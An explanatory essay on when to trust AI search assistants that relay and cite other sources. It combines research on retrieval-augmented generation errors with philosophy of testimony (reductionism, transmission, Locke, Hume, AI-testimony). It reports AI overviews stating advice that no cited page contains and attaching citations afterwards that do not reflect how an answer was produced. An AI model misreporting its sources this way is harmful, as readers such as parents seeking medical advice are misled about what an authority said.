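# When to Trust an AI Assistant That Reports What Other Sources Say

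## What it means for an AI assistant to relay testimony

Most of what a person knows about distant places, past events or their own medicines comes from what other people have told them. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for telling someone, in speech or writing, that something is so. They also use it for the telling as a reason to believe, and they disagree about what makes it a good reason. The source of a claim is the person, organisation or document it comes from. A relay is anyone or anything that passes the claim on without having established it.

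People often relay what others have said. A newsreader who announces that an earthquake measured 6.1 is relaying a measurement taken by seismologists. A court interpreter is responsible only for translating a witness's words accurately, so translating a lie faithfully is not a mistake. A friend who says "my doctor told me not to take ibuprofen" is a riskier relay. The doctor may have given that advice only because of the friend's kidneys, or may have said "for now" and the friend forgot it. The advice may even have come from a website. Another doctor might also have disagreed, which the friend has no way of knowing.

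AI assistants that search the web now do this job on a very large scale. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries with links above Google's search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, and that AI Mode, Google's conversational search, had more than 1 billion. The company's separate Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

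In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put several thousand health questions to Google and compared the resulting AI overviews with the pages they cited. One question came from a parent asking whether to call a doctor after her child had bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which did not appear in any of the cited pages.

### From a question to a cited answer

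These assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds documents and a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) writes an answer with those documents as input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a September 2025 research seminar, describes the visible result as a new kind of results page, which gives the user a text with references instead of the ten links a search engine used to return. The system takes five steps to get from the question to that text, and each step can introduce errors.

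The system begins by turning the question into searches. Google calls its version query fan-out and gives the example of someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds, for whom the model might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. ChatGPT also rewrites questions, and according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, saved memories can shape the rewriting. For example, if a vegan in San Francisco asks about nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for vegan ones. Rewriting helps when the system guesses well, but it can also leave out what the user wanted to know. If the parent's question had become a search for "child sleep after head injury", the results would have been about sleep, not about whether to call a doctor, which was her question.

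Next the system retrieves pages, or passages from them. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a RAG system modeled on commercial ones and catalogued its errors. Their system split documents into short passages before searching them, and this caused errors. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, it found a passage about the country's location but missed the one with the answer, that the country faces the ocean where 60% of the world's typhoons form. The missed passage used "the country" instead of the name. For a question about the financing of two companies, every top-ranked passage was about the same company.

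Retrieval usually returns more passages than the model will receive, so a second program scores them and forwards the best. In one example from Leung and colleagues, the question was which of two defendants had the longer prison sentence. The system retrieved the passage that gave H. Price's sentence as eight years but ranked it too low to forward. The answer named the other defendant, who was sentenced to four years, while stating that the documents did not mention Price's sentence. The second program can also forward irrelevant passages. In one case, passages that mentioned New York led the model to answer that a company traded on the New York Stock Exchange, though the documents did not establish whether it did. The order of the forwarded passages can matter too. Hagen and colleagues note that a model may perform better when irrelevant documents come first, whereas search engines put the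 most relevant results first because people read from the top.

The model then writes the answer. It can misstate a passage or add something that no passage contains, as when Leung and colleagues' system wrote that a hospital patient had a history of Parkinson's disease. It can also treat missing information as evidence that something didn't happen. In one case, the system retrieved material about a company's activities in 2018, none of it about fundraising, and answered that the company had raised no funds that December.

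The model may also answer from what it learned in training. This information is stored in the model's parameters, the numerical values that training sets, and it remains there when the model is given documents. Sometimes answering from training does no harm, because the learned answer is true. In the parent's case, it plausibly explains the error, because the training text very probably included the old and often-repeated advice to keep a child awake after a knock on the head.

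How often each step fails depends on the system. Leung and colleagues' setup got 832 of 3,108 English questions wrong. Their automated classifier traced about 60% of those errors to splitting the documents or searching them, and a third to writing the answer. Fabrication was the main fault in just 34 answers, compared with 178 in which the model misinterpreted a passage it had, so a user who checks only for invented facts is checking for one of the rarer faults. These figures are rough, because the classifier agreed with human annotators about the responsible step only 57.8% of the time. It tended to attribute errors to the writing that the humans attributed to the search, so the search's share is, if anything, too low. The system was untuned, and some simple changes, including splitting documents better and giving the model more passages, reduced the errors to 534.

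The last step is to attach citations. Some systems have the model write them together with the answer. Others search afterwards for pages that match the finished text. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that citations added afterwards cannot reflect how the model arrived at its answer. With either method, a citation can point to a page that lacks the claim, or credit one document with what another contains. It can also point to a page that does not exist, an error Wallat and colleagues consider relatively easy to spot and associate mainly with models that have no search. OpenAI warns ChatGPT's users that citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and advises them to open the cited page.

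Outsiders cannot tell which of these steps introduced the instruction to keep the child awake. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, describe a custom version of Google's Gemini model that works with the company's ranking systems, but Google does not publish how the overview's sources relate to the ordinary results. Agnoli and colleagues suggest two explanations that their data cannot distinguish: overviews may depend more on the model's training than on the retrieved pages, or the system may write a response and then look for citations that agree with it.

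### Four questions about trust

"Should I trust this?" is therefore too coarse a question to put to a relayed answer. It contains four:

- Is the source right?
- Did the source say this?
- Did the assistant use the source?
- Was the source a fair choice among those available?

Accuracy is whether a claim is true, regardless of its citation. The interpreter's lying witness fails this test, and so does a web page that was correct ten years ago but no longer is. Agnoli and colleagues used the bumped head only as an example of a statement that its citations did not support, so its accuracy has to be checked against medical advice. That advice mostly goes against the overview. Hackensack Meridian Health's *Should You Let Your Child Sleep if You Suspect a Head Injury?* (2021), from an American hospital network, advises parents to let the child rest, with occasional checks, if they do not suspect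 a concussion and the child has normal colour and breathing. It says there is no medical need to keep a child awake after a head injury. Alder Hey's *Advice following Emergency Department attendance*, from an English children's hospital, says normal naps and sleep are fine for children the emergency department has already seen. A parent who suspects a concussion and has not yet reached a doctor is in neither group. As a general rule, though, "keep the child awake" looks wrong.

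A citation supports a sentence when the cited page contains what the sentence says. Some researchers, including Wallat and colleagues, call this citation correctness. The instruction to the parent did not have this support.

The overview's instruction was probably both unsupported by its citation and inaccurate, which makes the two failures easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. If the overview had cited a page that recommends keeping the child awake, the instruction would have been fully supported but no better as advice. If it had told the parent to let the child sleep and linked to a page that only lists warning signs, the advice would have matched the hospitals', but the citation would not have supported it. A parent who opens the link and finds the instruction there knows that the overview relayed its source correctly, but doesn't yet know whether to wake the child.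 Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between support and accuracy across the overviews they studied.

Support is often a matter of degree, because an assistant seldom copies a whole sentence. Summary fidelity is how far a summary keeps the content, scope and hedging of its source. KidsHealth's *Caring For Your Child After A Head Injury*, a New Zealand guide for parents, states that parents who bring a child home from the doctor's clinic at night can let the child sleep. If they come home during the day and the child wants to sleep, they should wake the child after two hours. A summary that said only "let your child sleep" would keep the gist but omit the visit to the doctor and the two-hour limit on daytime sleep. Misattribution, a separate fault, is crediting a claim to a source that did not make it, to the wrong publisher, or to a page that does not exist. The friend who read something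 online and credited it to a doctor misattributed it, even if all the advice was sound.

It is harder to tell from outside whether the assistant used the source. A citation is faithful when the model used the cited document to produce the statement, rather than attaching it afterwards. Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for faithfulness: the document must have been retrieved for the answer, support the statement, and have causally influenced it.

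Wallat and colleagues use the capital of Germany as an example. A model can answer "Berlin" without any documents. Suppose the search returns one page stating that Berlin is the capital and another praising the city's nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first page and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model answers from training and then cites that page because it agrees, the user sees the same answer and citation, but Wallat and colleagues call the citation post-rationalised. The model may also match a page to its answer on a shared word alone and cite the nightlife page, which gives a true answer a useless reference. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

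For a simple fact like a capital city, a reliable page that supports the claim seems to be good evidence, however the system found it. This is less reassuring where sources conflict. The web contains pages in favour of most things, so a system that settles on an answer and then searches for agreement will often find some. The link then shows that somebody agrees with the answer, which is much weaker than showing that the system reached it by reading the evidence. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where the documents are complex enough that a quick comparison of sentence and page may not reveal a mismatch.

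An overview can also mislead through its choice of sources. An overview about weedy lawns could correctly report a herbicide maker's advice, from a page the model really used, and leave out everyone who recommends doing without herbicides. The reader would get a lopsided picture even though every citation was accurate. Overviews do choose differently from ordinary search. For the health questions that Agnoli and colleagues studied, overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages that Google ranked in its top five. Xu and colleagues used trending searches on many topics and found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews were absent from the first page of results. These different choices aren't necessarily worse, and Google's ranking is hardly a neutral standard of fairness. But readers can't tell whether the choice was fair by opening the cited pages, because the pages that would show it to be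 unfair are not linked.

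## Whether a relayed claim keeps the authority of its source

A walker warns a friend that the shrub beside the path is Pacific poison oak, and the friend asks how she knows. She might have heard it from a neighbour who knows a little about plants, or from a botanist who studies that species. The friend has better reason to believe her if it was the botanist, even though the walker's own knowledge of botany is the same in both cases. Some of the botanist's authority therefore seems to reach the friend, who never met the botanist. This example is slightly adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*.

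A user who sees a hospital's name beside a piece of medical advice may reason in the same way. Whether she is entitled to depends on what a hearer gains from testimony, which philosophers dispute, and on how much of that remains when an assistant relays the claim.

### Reasons to believe a speaker

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. The hearer must also have no defeater, which is a good reason to think the statement false. The name comes from the idea that believing testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. The hearer hears the statement, remembers that such statements have usually been true, and infers that this one is too. Reductionists worry mainly about gullibility. If nobody needed positive reasons, a reader could justifiably believe an unknown blogger's post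 just because nothing counted against it.

Global reductionists want reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in 1992 that nobody has personally checked enough testimony to have such reasons. Someone who confirms Alice's statement by asking Bill needs a third person to vouch for Bill. Elizabeth Fricker objected that testimony covers too many subjects to have a single reliability, since friends are usually right about their own taste in music but less often about politics. Similarly, a user who has found an assistant right about recipes and opening hours has learned little about its answers on drug interactions.

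Local reductionists, such as Fricker, think a hearer needs reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular subject and occasion. Fricker expects the hearer to keep watching for signs of untrustworthiness. O'Brien (2020), in *Humeanism and the Epistemology of Testimony*, gives nervousness, confusion, twitching and a lack of eye contact as examples. Some critics argue from social psychology that people detect falsehood poorly even face to face. The reader of an AI summary has no face to watch, and an unsupported sentence can read as smoothly as a correct one. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new problem. A local reductionist could still rely on a track record if she had checked enough of the assistant's answers on the subject against the facts. Published accuracy figures would help her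 less than they seem to, because they are also testimony.

Local reductionism can look too strict. A traveller who has just arrived in a country asks a stranger the way to her hotel, and seems justified in believing the answer although she knows almost nothing about the stranger. Small children seem to learn from their parents long before they can check whether their parents are reliable. Fricker exempts childhood, but Axel Gelfert, whose argument O'Brien discusses, replies that adults return to the child's position whenever they enter a new field, because they must trust some teachers before they can tell good ones from bad. Many people who consult an assistant are in that position. The parent asks about a bumped head because she doesn't know the answer, so she is also badly placed to judge the sources.

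Non-reductionists think a hearer is entitled to believe what people tell her unless she has a reason for doubt. The view goes back to Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that humans are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. Opponents cite the blogger again, along with a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey in which aliens drop a notebook that appears to be in English and to report that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but it would be odd to believe it.

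Reid's argument covers only part of what an assistant's user relies on. Human honesty may be a reason to trust the hospital staff who wrote a leaflet, but it is no reason to think that a program retrieved the right leaflet or included the conditions stated in it. So a non-reductionist can presume the source is true and still want evidence that the assistant relayed it accurately. OpenAI's warning that citations can be wrong probably doesn't cancel the presumption by itself, any more than a newspaper's corrections column does, because it applies equally to every answer and doesn't help the user decide which one to doubt.

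Lackey's compromise is that the speaker must in fact be reliable, but the hearer needs only enough reason to make her reliance not irrational. This seems the most workable demand for readers of AI summaries. Awkwardly, though, if two users read equally polished answers from a good assistant and a bad one, and could not tell which was which, only the user of the good assistant would be justified. Critics raise a similar case against any view that depends on the speaker's actual reliability. If two strangers report on the traffic on two roads, and the hearer has no reason to prefer either, it is hard to accept that she may believe only the one who happens to be reliable.

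### When the relay knows nothing

According to the transmission view, testimony passes knowledge from speaker to hearer and cannot create it. The view has two parts, which philosophers attack separately:

- Necessity: a hearer knows something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it.
- Sufficiency: if the speaker knows it, and the hearer believes it on the speaker's testimony with no undefeated reason for doubt, then the hearer knows it too.

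Lackey argues against sufficiency with the case of Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin tells him. Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, and Quinn believes him. Quinn would have believed this even with massive evidence that Kevin was lying, so critics deny that he knows it. A user who accepts every sentence that has a link beside it is much like Quinn, even when the linked page's author knows the subject well.

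The claim that a speaker must know what she passes on matters more for AI relays. If it is true, and an assistant knows nothing, it seems that nobody could learn anything from an assistant. Carter and Nickel describe a household version of this problem in *On Testimony and Transmission*. Rupert has laryngitis and a broken internet connection, so his eight-year-old son Ian telephones the provider and repeats the instructions aloud. Ian doesn't understand them, but Rupert fixes the connection. Defenders of the transmission view can reply that the testimony is the provider's, and that Ian is only passing on hearsay, much as an answering machine would. That reply fits an assistant that reproduces a passage unchanged better than one that selects and rewrites, since a boy who merged the advice of two providers into one set of instructions would no longer resemble an answering machine.

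In Lackey's best-known case, the relay is a person, so it can't be described as a machine. Stella, a devout Christian who teaches nine- and ten-year-olds, believes on faith that evolutionary theory is false. But she thinks she should teach what the evidence supports, so she consults reliable books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Knowing something requires believing it, so Stella doesn't know that they did, but her pupils apparently come to know it from her.

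Paul Faulkner accepts that the pupils know, but replies that their knowledge came from the scientists behind Stella's books, even though Stella herself lacked it. Lackey answers that the pupils don't need to inherit knowledge from anyone, because they know through the reliability of Stella's words.

Robert Audi argues that if pupils rely only on their teacher, Stella, and she would teach whatever the school required, true or false, their belief is too precarious to be knowledge. If they also have reason to think the school teaches only truths, they do know, but not from testimony alone. The argument has some force for AI relays too. If a system would have passed on a false page just as readily, its user's belief is precarious unless the user has a separate reason to think the system picks good pages.

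Sebastian Kletzl proposes that Stella is really asserting that the experts say humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, which she does know. A lecturer on Plato's *Parmenides* will switch between saying "Plato says" and stating the doctrine directly while still reporting Plato, and Kletzl thinks Stella is doing the same.

Carter and Nickel try to counter Faulkner's longer chain with a case in which nobody along the chain knows the claim. A religious physicist observes a particle whose existence counts against a tenet of his faith. Two equally religious colleagues repeat the experiment and approve the paper, and Stella chooses to teach the result in an elective class. None of the four believes it. No school told Stella to teach the result, which is part of the answer to Audi. The case is contrived, but a more ordinary one has the same structure. An automatic weather station posts a wind speed that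 no person reads, and an assistant relays it to a sailor. The sailor seems to learn the wind speed although nobody knew it before. A defender of transmission could say that the sailor has read an instrument at a distance and that no testimony was involved.

The dispute affects how much citation faithfulness matters. On Faulkner's account, the knowledge must come from someone in the chain that produced the answer. If a model answers from training and then attaches a page that agrees, the page's author was not in that chain. On Lackey's account, this is harmless as long as the whole process reliably produces true sentences. A user who opens the page and reads it avoids this problem, because she then has the author's testimony directly.

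### The source's evidence and the source's word

On the inheritance view, a hearer's belief rests on whatever evidence justifies the speaker's. If a mathematician proves a theorem and tells a friend, the friend's belief rests on the proof, which he may never have seen and couldn't follow. The thesis *The Nature of Testimonial Justification* defends a related view. It argues that neither the hearer's own evidence nor the reliability of the process fully explains why the hearer's belief is justified, and that justification must sometimes pass from speaker to hearer.

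If a relayed claim keeps the authority of its source, a parent who gets a hospital's advice through an AI assistant can rely on the hospital's clinical experience, but only for what the hospital claimed. If the advice applies to children whom a doctor has examined, and the assistant leaves out that condition, the parent receives a broader claim for which the hospital may have no evidence.

Lackey also gives a counterexample to the view that a hearer inherits justification from the speaker. An optometrist tells Persia that her eye drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. He is wrong, though she has no reason to think so. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park and tells her friend Fred. Given the warning, Persia is not justified in believing there is a badger there. Fred never heard the warning and seems to be justified, so he can't have inherited his justification from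 her. Missing the warning doesn't harm Fred, but only because the warning was mistaken. An assistant that leaves out a page's warning puts its reader in Fred's position, except that the missing warning is usually worth having.

Defenders of the assurance view look at the relationship between speaker and hearer instead. When someone tells another person something, she invites that person to trust her and guarantees that what she says is true. An assurance has to be given deliberately, whereas a fingerprint is evidence even if its owner left it by accident. They conclude that an assurance justifies belief in some way other than by being evidence.

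Lackey uses an eavesdropper to test whether a speaker's assurance helps justify a listener's belief. A friend tells someone that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. Evelyn knows as much about the friend as the person addressed does, and is just as good at judging what people say. The friend gave her no assurance, yet her belief seems just as justified. The assurance therefore appears to add nothing to the justification, though it may matter in another way, since only the person addressed can reproach the friend if the shop is shut.

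An assistant's user is often in a worse position than Evelyn. Evelyn heard the friend's actual words, and an open shop is open to everybody. Alder Hey wrote its head injury advice for parents whose children its emergency department had already seen, so a parent who reads that advice in an overview is overhearing it, and it may not apply to her child. A publisher that writes for the general public can more plausibly claim to address any reader, but it still vouches only for its own sentences, not for a paraphrase it has never seen. The user may benefit from a source's evidence through an assistant, but she rarely has the source's assurance that what she reads is true.

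### Whether testimony weakens with each remove

Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, thought that testimony gets weaker each time someone passes it on. He began from a rule of English law that a court would accept an attested copy of a record but not a copy of that copy, however credible the witnesses to it. Likewise, a credible man who vouches for what he knows gives good proof, an equally credible man who repeats his report gives weaker proof, and a third who repeats the second man's report gives weaker proof still.

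Locke criticized people who treated old opinions as certain because many writers had repeated them. He wrote that a claim resting on one witness gains nothing when hundreds cite it afterwards. He added that anyone who had examined writers' citations knew how little credit quotations deserve when the originals are missing, and that "quotations of quotations" deserve even less. Similarly, if an AI assistant's answer links to five pages that all repeat one press release, the user has only one source for the claim.

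Applied strictly, Locke's rule would discredit much of what schoolteachers say, since they mostly pass on what they learned from textbooks, newspapers and other people, as Martini (2017) points out in *Hearsay viewed through the lens of trust, reputation and coherence*. It would discredit ancient history even more, because the evidence has passed through many people and will pass through more.

In *Of unphilosophical probability*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume thought it contrary to common sense that posterity could ever doubt Julius Caesar's existence, so long as printing and scholarship continued. He argued that the links in the chain of testimony, though innumerable, are all of one kind and depend on the "fidelity of Printers and Copists", so anyone who understands one link understands them all. He conceded that if each link were only probable, every tradition would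 eventually lose its force, but he denied that this was the right way to view them.

O'Brien sets out three readings of this passage. Elizabeth Anscombe saw a problem for Hume, since he would be supporting belief in Caesar with links for which people have even less evidence than they have for Caesar. Robert Fogelin thought Hume's point was that the belief survives only because people become muddled when they think about the chain. Donald Livingston thought that readers trust historians by default, without reasoning back through the copies, and O'Brien builds on this to argue that Hume was not a reductionist about history. The choice of reading matters for the quarrel with Locke because, on Fogelin's reading, Hume explains why people go on believing in Caesar but does not show that they should.

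George Berkeley presents both sides in his dialogue *Alciphron*, which McGrew quotes at length in *The Forgotten Legacy* (2018). The sceptic asks how closely a picture would resemble the original after a hundred painters had copied it, each from the one before. His opponent answers that a text is easier to copy faithfully than a picture, and that a manuscript can last more than a thousand years, so a tradition of sixteen centuries may need only two or three links. Caraway's *Testimony* (1994), a review of Coady's 1992 book, lists Locke's view among the book's paradoxes because it implies that history will eventually disappear. Coady's definition of everyday testimony requires the speaker to have the relevant competence or authority, but does not require first-hand evidence, as courts usually do.

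Locke and Hume are partly talking about different kinds of relay. Hume's printers reproduce the words, and a reader can catch many of their mistakes by comparing copies, whereas Locke's hearsay passes through somebody's understanding and comes out in other words. An assistant does some of each, since it fetches passages verbatim and then rewrites them. Hume's defence also depends on the links in the chain being alike. He allowed that a long chain of dissimilar links, each considered separately, would destroy belief. Searching, ranking, writing and attaching citations are dissimilar operations that fail in different ways, so trusting one is no reason to trust the others. For summaries, then, Locke's warning that testimony weakens at each remove seems the better guide, although how much they lose has to be measured. Unlike Locke's third-hand witness, a working hyperlink gives readers a way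 back to the original.

### "The maker says" and a footnote to the maker

Someone who says "Galileo said that the earth moves" is making a claim about Galileo without herself saying that the earth moves. Linguists and philosophers call this an indirect report, because it gives the content of what Galileo said without quoting him. Wieland, in *Indirect Reports and Pragmatics*, describes the reporter as mentioning the content rather than using it, which puts some distance between her and the claim. Some languages mark this distance in their grammar. German newspapers, for example, put a politician's reported claims in a special verb form. Łukasiewicz (2020) argues that the way many languages mark information sources fits badly with certain arguments for non-reductionism.

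An assistant can write "The maker says this weedkiller is safe for dogs once it dries", or it can write "This weedkiller is safe for dogs once it dries" and add a small link to the maker's website. If the maker is wrong, only the second version is false. The first version also shows the reader that the claim comes from a company with something to sell. In the second, she has to look at the link to find that out, and even then she can't tell whether it marks where the claim came from, offers evidence for it, or suggests further reading. Kletzl's treatment of the Plato lecturer would make the second version an implicit report, since anyone who challenged it would end up at the maker's page. That reading is generous, because the assistant may have written the sentence before it found the page.

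Explicit reports also leave plenty of room for error, as Wieland's examples show. If a woman says she had delicious nachos for dinner, a reporter can safely leave out "delicious". But if she says she had low-fat nachos, leaving out "low-fat" spoils the report for somebody who wants to know whether she ate anything healthy. If a professor says "I didn't fail any students", a listener can fairly report the professor as saying that Maryanne passed, as long as Maryanne was one of those students. Someone who remarks that the room is stuffy may well want a window open, but it is doubtful that she said she wanted one open.

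A report therefore has to keep the details its audience needs. A parent at home needs to know that the advice applies only if a doctor has seen the child, but someone comparing the layout of hospital leaflets doesn't. "The hospital says your child can sleep" is a fair report of general advice only if the child is one the advice covers, just as the report about Maryanne is fair only if she was in the class.

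### Reporting an authority, and claims that no source made

Ted Mark, a philosopher at Loyola Marymount University, has proposed treating language models as producers of indirect reports. The proposal appears in the abstract of a talk for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026). On Mark's account, a user is justified in believing a claim on the basis of a model's output if four conditions hold:

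1. The speaker whom the model reports is an authority on the subject to which the claim belongs.
2. There is an utterance in which that speaker asserts the claim.
3. The model reliably reports the content of the assertion.
4. The user justifiably believes that the model is a reliable reporter of it.

The instruction to keep a child awake fails as a report of the overview's cited pages because none of them contained it. The fourth condition brings back the dispute between reductionists and non-reductionists, since the abstract leaves open what would justify the user's belief in the model. Surprisingly, the user also needs no reason to think the speaker is an authority, as long as the speaker is one. A user who had never heard of the cited organisation could therefore meet all four conditions by luck, and a reductionist would surely want a fifth condition.

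The abstract also contains a tension. It describes models as reporting what a speaker *would* say in response to a prompt, but the second condition requires the speaker to have actually asserted something. A model that makes a good guess at what a hospital would advise isn't reporting advice the hospital gave.

Even when all the conditions hold, the user should be careful how far she defers. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's testimony replaces a hearer's other reasons for or against a claim. Her critics think the hearer should weigh the testimony alongside those reasons, as one very strong reason. The critics' view is safer for a relayed claim, because the authority may not have said what is attributed to it. A parent who can see that her child is getting worse should not disregard what she sees because an AI overview attributes reassuring advice to a hospital.

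Mark's conditions fit an answer that reports one speaker, but many answers combine several. Suppose a theatre states on its website that a play ends at 10:15 pm, and a bus company states on its website that the last bus leaves the station at 10:40 pm. A user asks whether she can see the play and still get home by bus. The assistant answers, "Yes, you can catch the last bus after the play", and links to both pages. The theatre is an authority on its plays and the bus company on its buses, so the conditions can hold for both times. They fail for the answer, because neither organisation has asserted that anyone can see the play and catch the bus.

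The user may still be justified in believing it, since Mark presents the conditions as sufficient for justification and does not call them necessary. Her justification would have to come from the two reported times and an inference that needs facts neither page supplies, such as how long the walk to the station takes and whether the timetable applies on the night of the play. If the walk takes forty minutes, the answer is false even though both pages are correct and the assistant read them correctly. Opening the links would not reveal the mistake unless she also thought about the walk. She could make the inference herself, without guessing what the assistant assumed, if it gave her the two times and stated its assumption about the walk instead of answering only "yes".

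Combining sources can also hide a disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against the inheritance view with a case in which two detectives investigate a theft of curry. Each tells the hearer that there was exactly one thief. The hearer seems justified in believing them, but one detective's evidence points to Steph and the other's to Seth, so the combined evidence does not support a single thief. A summary that read "both detectives conclude that there was one thief" would report each detective accurately. But a reader would naturally take their agreement as confirmation, and would be less confident if she knew whom each one suspected.

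Groups sometimes testify to things that none of their members believed. Deborah Tollefsen's example is a report from the United Nations Population Commission, whose members had divided up the research. One might have known that North America's population was rising, another that Central America's was steady and a third that South America's was falling. Nobody had put the three findings together until the report came out, yet the combined claim seems to be the commission's testimony. The theatre and the bus company, by contrast, never agreed to pool their information, and neither published the conclusion under its own name, so the user who misses her bus has no complaint against either. If anyone told her that she would catch it, it was the assistant, and philosophers disagree about whether an assistant can assert anything. For a speaker to count as making assertions, *AI assertion* requires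 that those who deal with the speaker can sanction it.

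## Whether the assistant itself testifies

The user who missed her bus may want to know whom to blame, and whether she was foolish to believe the answer. Both questions depend on what the assistant was doing when it wrote "Yes, you can catch the last bus after the play". It may have been like an instrument giving a bad reading, or it may have told her something, much as a person would. Or it may have been supposed to direct her to the theatre's and the bus company's pages, in which case she stopped reading too soon. Philosophers have defended versions of all three views.

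### Reading an instrument

A driver who sees the fuel gauge at the halfway mark believes that the tank is half full. Sanford Goldberg calls this an instrument-based belief, meaning one formed by relying on an instrument's output. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) compares three accounts of what justifies such beliefs. According to Alan Millar, the driver's belief is justified because the fuel in the tank causes the needle's position and the driver has learned to recognise what that position means. Ernest Sosa thinks the justification comes from experience, because each correct reading gives the user more reason to rely on the next. Keith Lehrer sets a stricter standard, under which someone who uses a microscope must also accept the theory behind it and be able to answer objections to what it shows.

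Sosa's account is the easiest to apply to an assistant, since few users could defend the theory behind a language model. Trust would be reasonable if the assistant had usually been right about questions of the same kind. But using an assistant often doesn't show how often it is right. A driver with a faulty fuel gauge finds out when the car stops, but someone who follows slightly wrong advice about a medicine may never find out. Freiman objects that Sosa does not explain how a user learns that an instrument is reliable, which is the main difficulty with assistants.

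Freiman also thinks these accounts leave out what the output says. They help us assess whether a phone charger's green light works, but they help little with the sentence "the battery is full". This matters more when the output is a summary. An assistant might reliably report the gist of hospital leaflets but often drop their conditions, and a single reliability figure would not show that.

Goldberg argues in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief* that relying on a person differs from relying on a clock. Assessing a belief that someone took from a speaker also requires considering how the speaker arrived at it, so the process that produced the belief extends across both people. Goldberg denies that it extends into a clock in the same way. Elsewhere, Goldberg remarks that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their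 own use of the program, never the computer. On the instrument account, then, the user who missed her bus can complain to the company that made the assistant, unless she used it for something it was not fit for.

### Something like testimony

People usually treat assistants differently from gauges. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) concludes that people ordinarily treat chatbots as informants, although some researchers and other expert users treat the output as data to verify. It points out that people argue with chatbots and get annoyed by evasive answers, and that companies build chatbots to apologise and correct themselves. People may still be wrong to treat a machine as an informant.

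Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three assumptions that lead philosophers to deny that machines can testify. They assume that a testifier intends to testify, that others can judge her as rational and responsible, and that she can be trusted and not merely relied on. The last assumption draws heavily on Annette Baier's view that people can betray us while objects can only disappoint us. The assumption about intention looks the weakest, because readers learn from private diaries whose writers never meant to tell them anything.

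Freiman leaves these assumptions in place for people and gives machines a category of their own. Freiman and Boaz Miller had earlier used the name "quasi-testimony", and Freiman's developed version is "AI-testimony". It has three conditions:

- The output states a proposition, or allows the user to infer one.
- An AI system generated the proposition and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved.
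- Receiving it feels similar to receiving testimony from a person, which is a matter of degree.

These conditions exclude a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach the pads. They also exclude a phone that reads out a text message from Freiman's brother, because the testimony is still the brother's. They include a chatbot that uses World Health Organization figures to report the number of COVID-19 vaccine doses given worldwide, since no person thought of that sentence or decided to send it. By this standard, most answers that cite sources are AI-testimony, even if every fact in them comes from a cited page.

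Classifying an assistant's answers as AI-testimony gives users little help in deciding when to believe them. Freiman's definition of knowledge from AI-testimony requires the proposition to be true but does not require the system to be reliable, so, read literally, a lucky guess by the system would give the user knowledge. The classification also doesn't settle who is responsible for an error. Freiman spreads responsibility over the "many hands" that build and run a system, and leaves how to divide it for later work.

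Some philosophers think a separate category is unnecessary. Green argues that a belief can have the same content and support whether it comes from a person or a machine, and that the hearer uses the same abilities in both cases. Freiman replies that treating the two alike would credit machines with intentions and responsibility. More recently, Weng Hong (*How is "AI testimony" possible?*, 2026) has accepted that AI can testify and argued that "quasi-testimony" adds nothing. If so, theories of human testimony, including non-reductionism, apply directly to assistants, although Reid defended non-reductionism by appealing to human honesty.

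### Whether anyone stands behind the words

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn hold that a speaker can make assertions only if others can sanction it and its outputs have a descriptive function, which roughly means that they are supposed to represent how things are. They argue that a language model fails the descriptive requirement after its initial training, when it has learned only to continue text. Developers often train models further for "correctness" or for "groundedness", which usually means keeping to what the sources support. Butlin and Viebahn allow that a model with this extra training may meet the descriptive requirement. This probably applies to many assistants that cite web pages, but they think such models still cannot make assertions, because nobody can sanction them.

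*Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares an AI assistant to a faulty thermometer. People trust a faulty thermometer less, but this does not sanction it, because it cannot respond to their distrust and has no interests for that distrust to affect. The comparison is only partly convincing, because companies use human feedback to train chatbots, so complaints can eventually change what an assistant writes. But the company makes the change, and it is hard to see what the assistant loses by it. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether AI systems have interests.

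Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further and argue that chatbots have minds and perform full speech acts. Peter Graham examined their argument at UC Irvine's conference. If Cappelen and Dever are right, the assistant really did tell the user that she would catch her bus, and she could blame it, but she would still have no obvious way to hold it accountable for the mistake.

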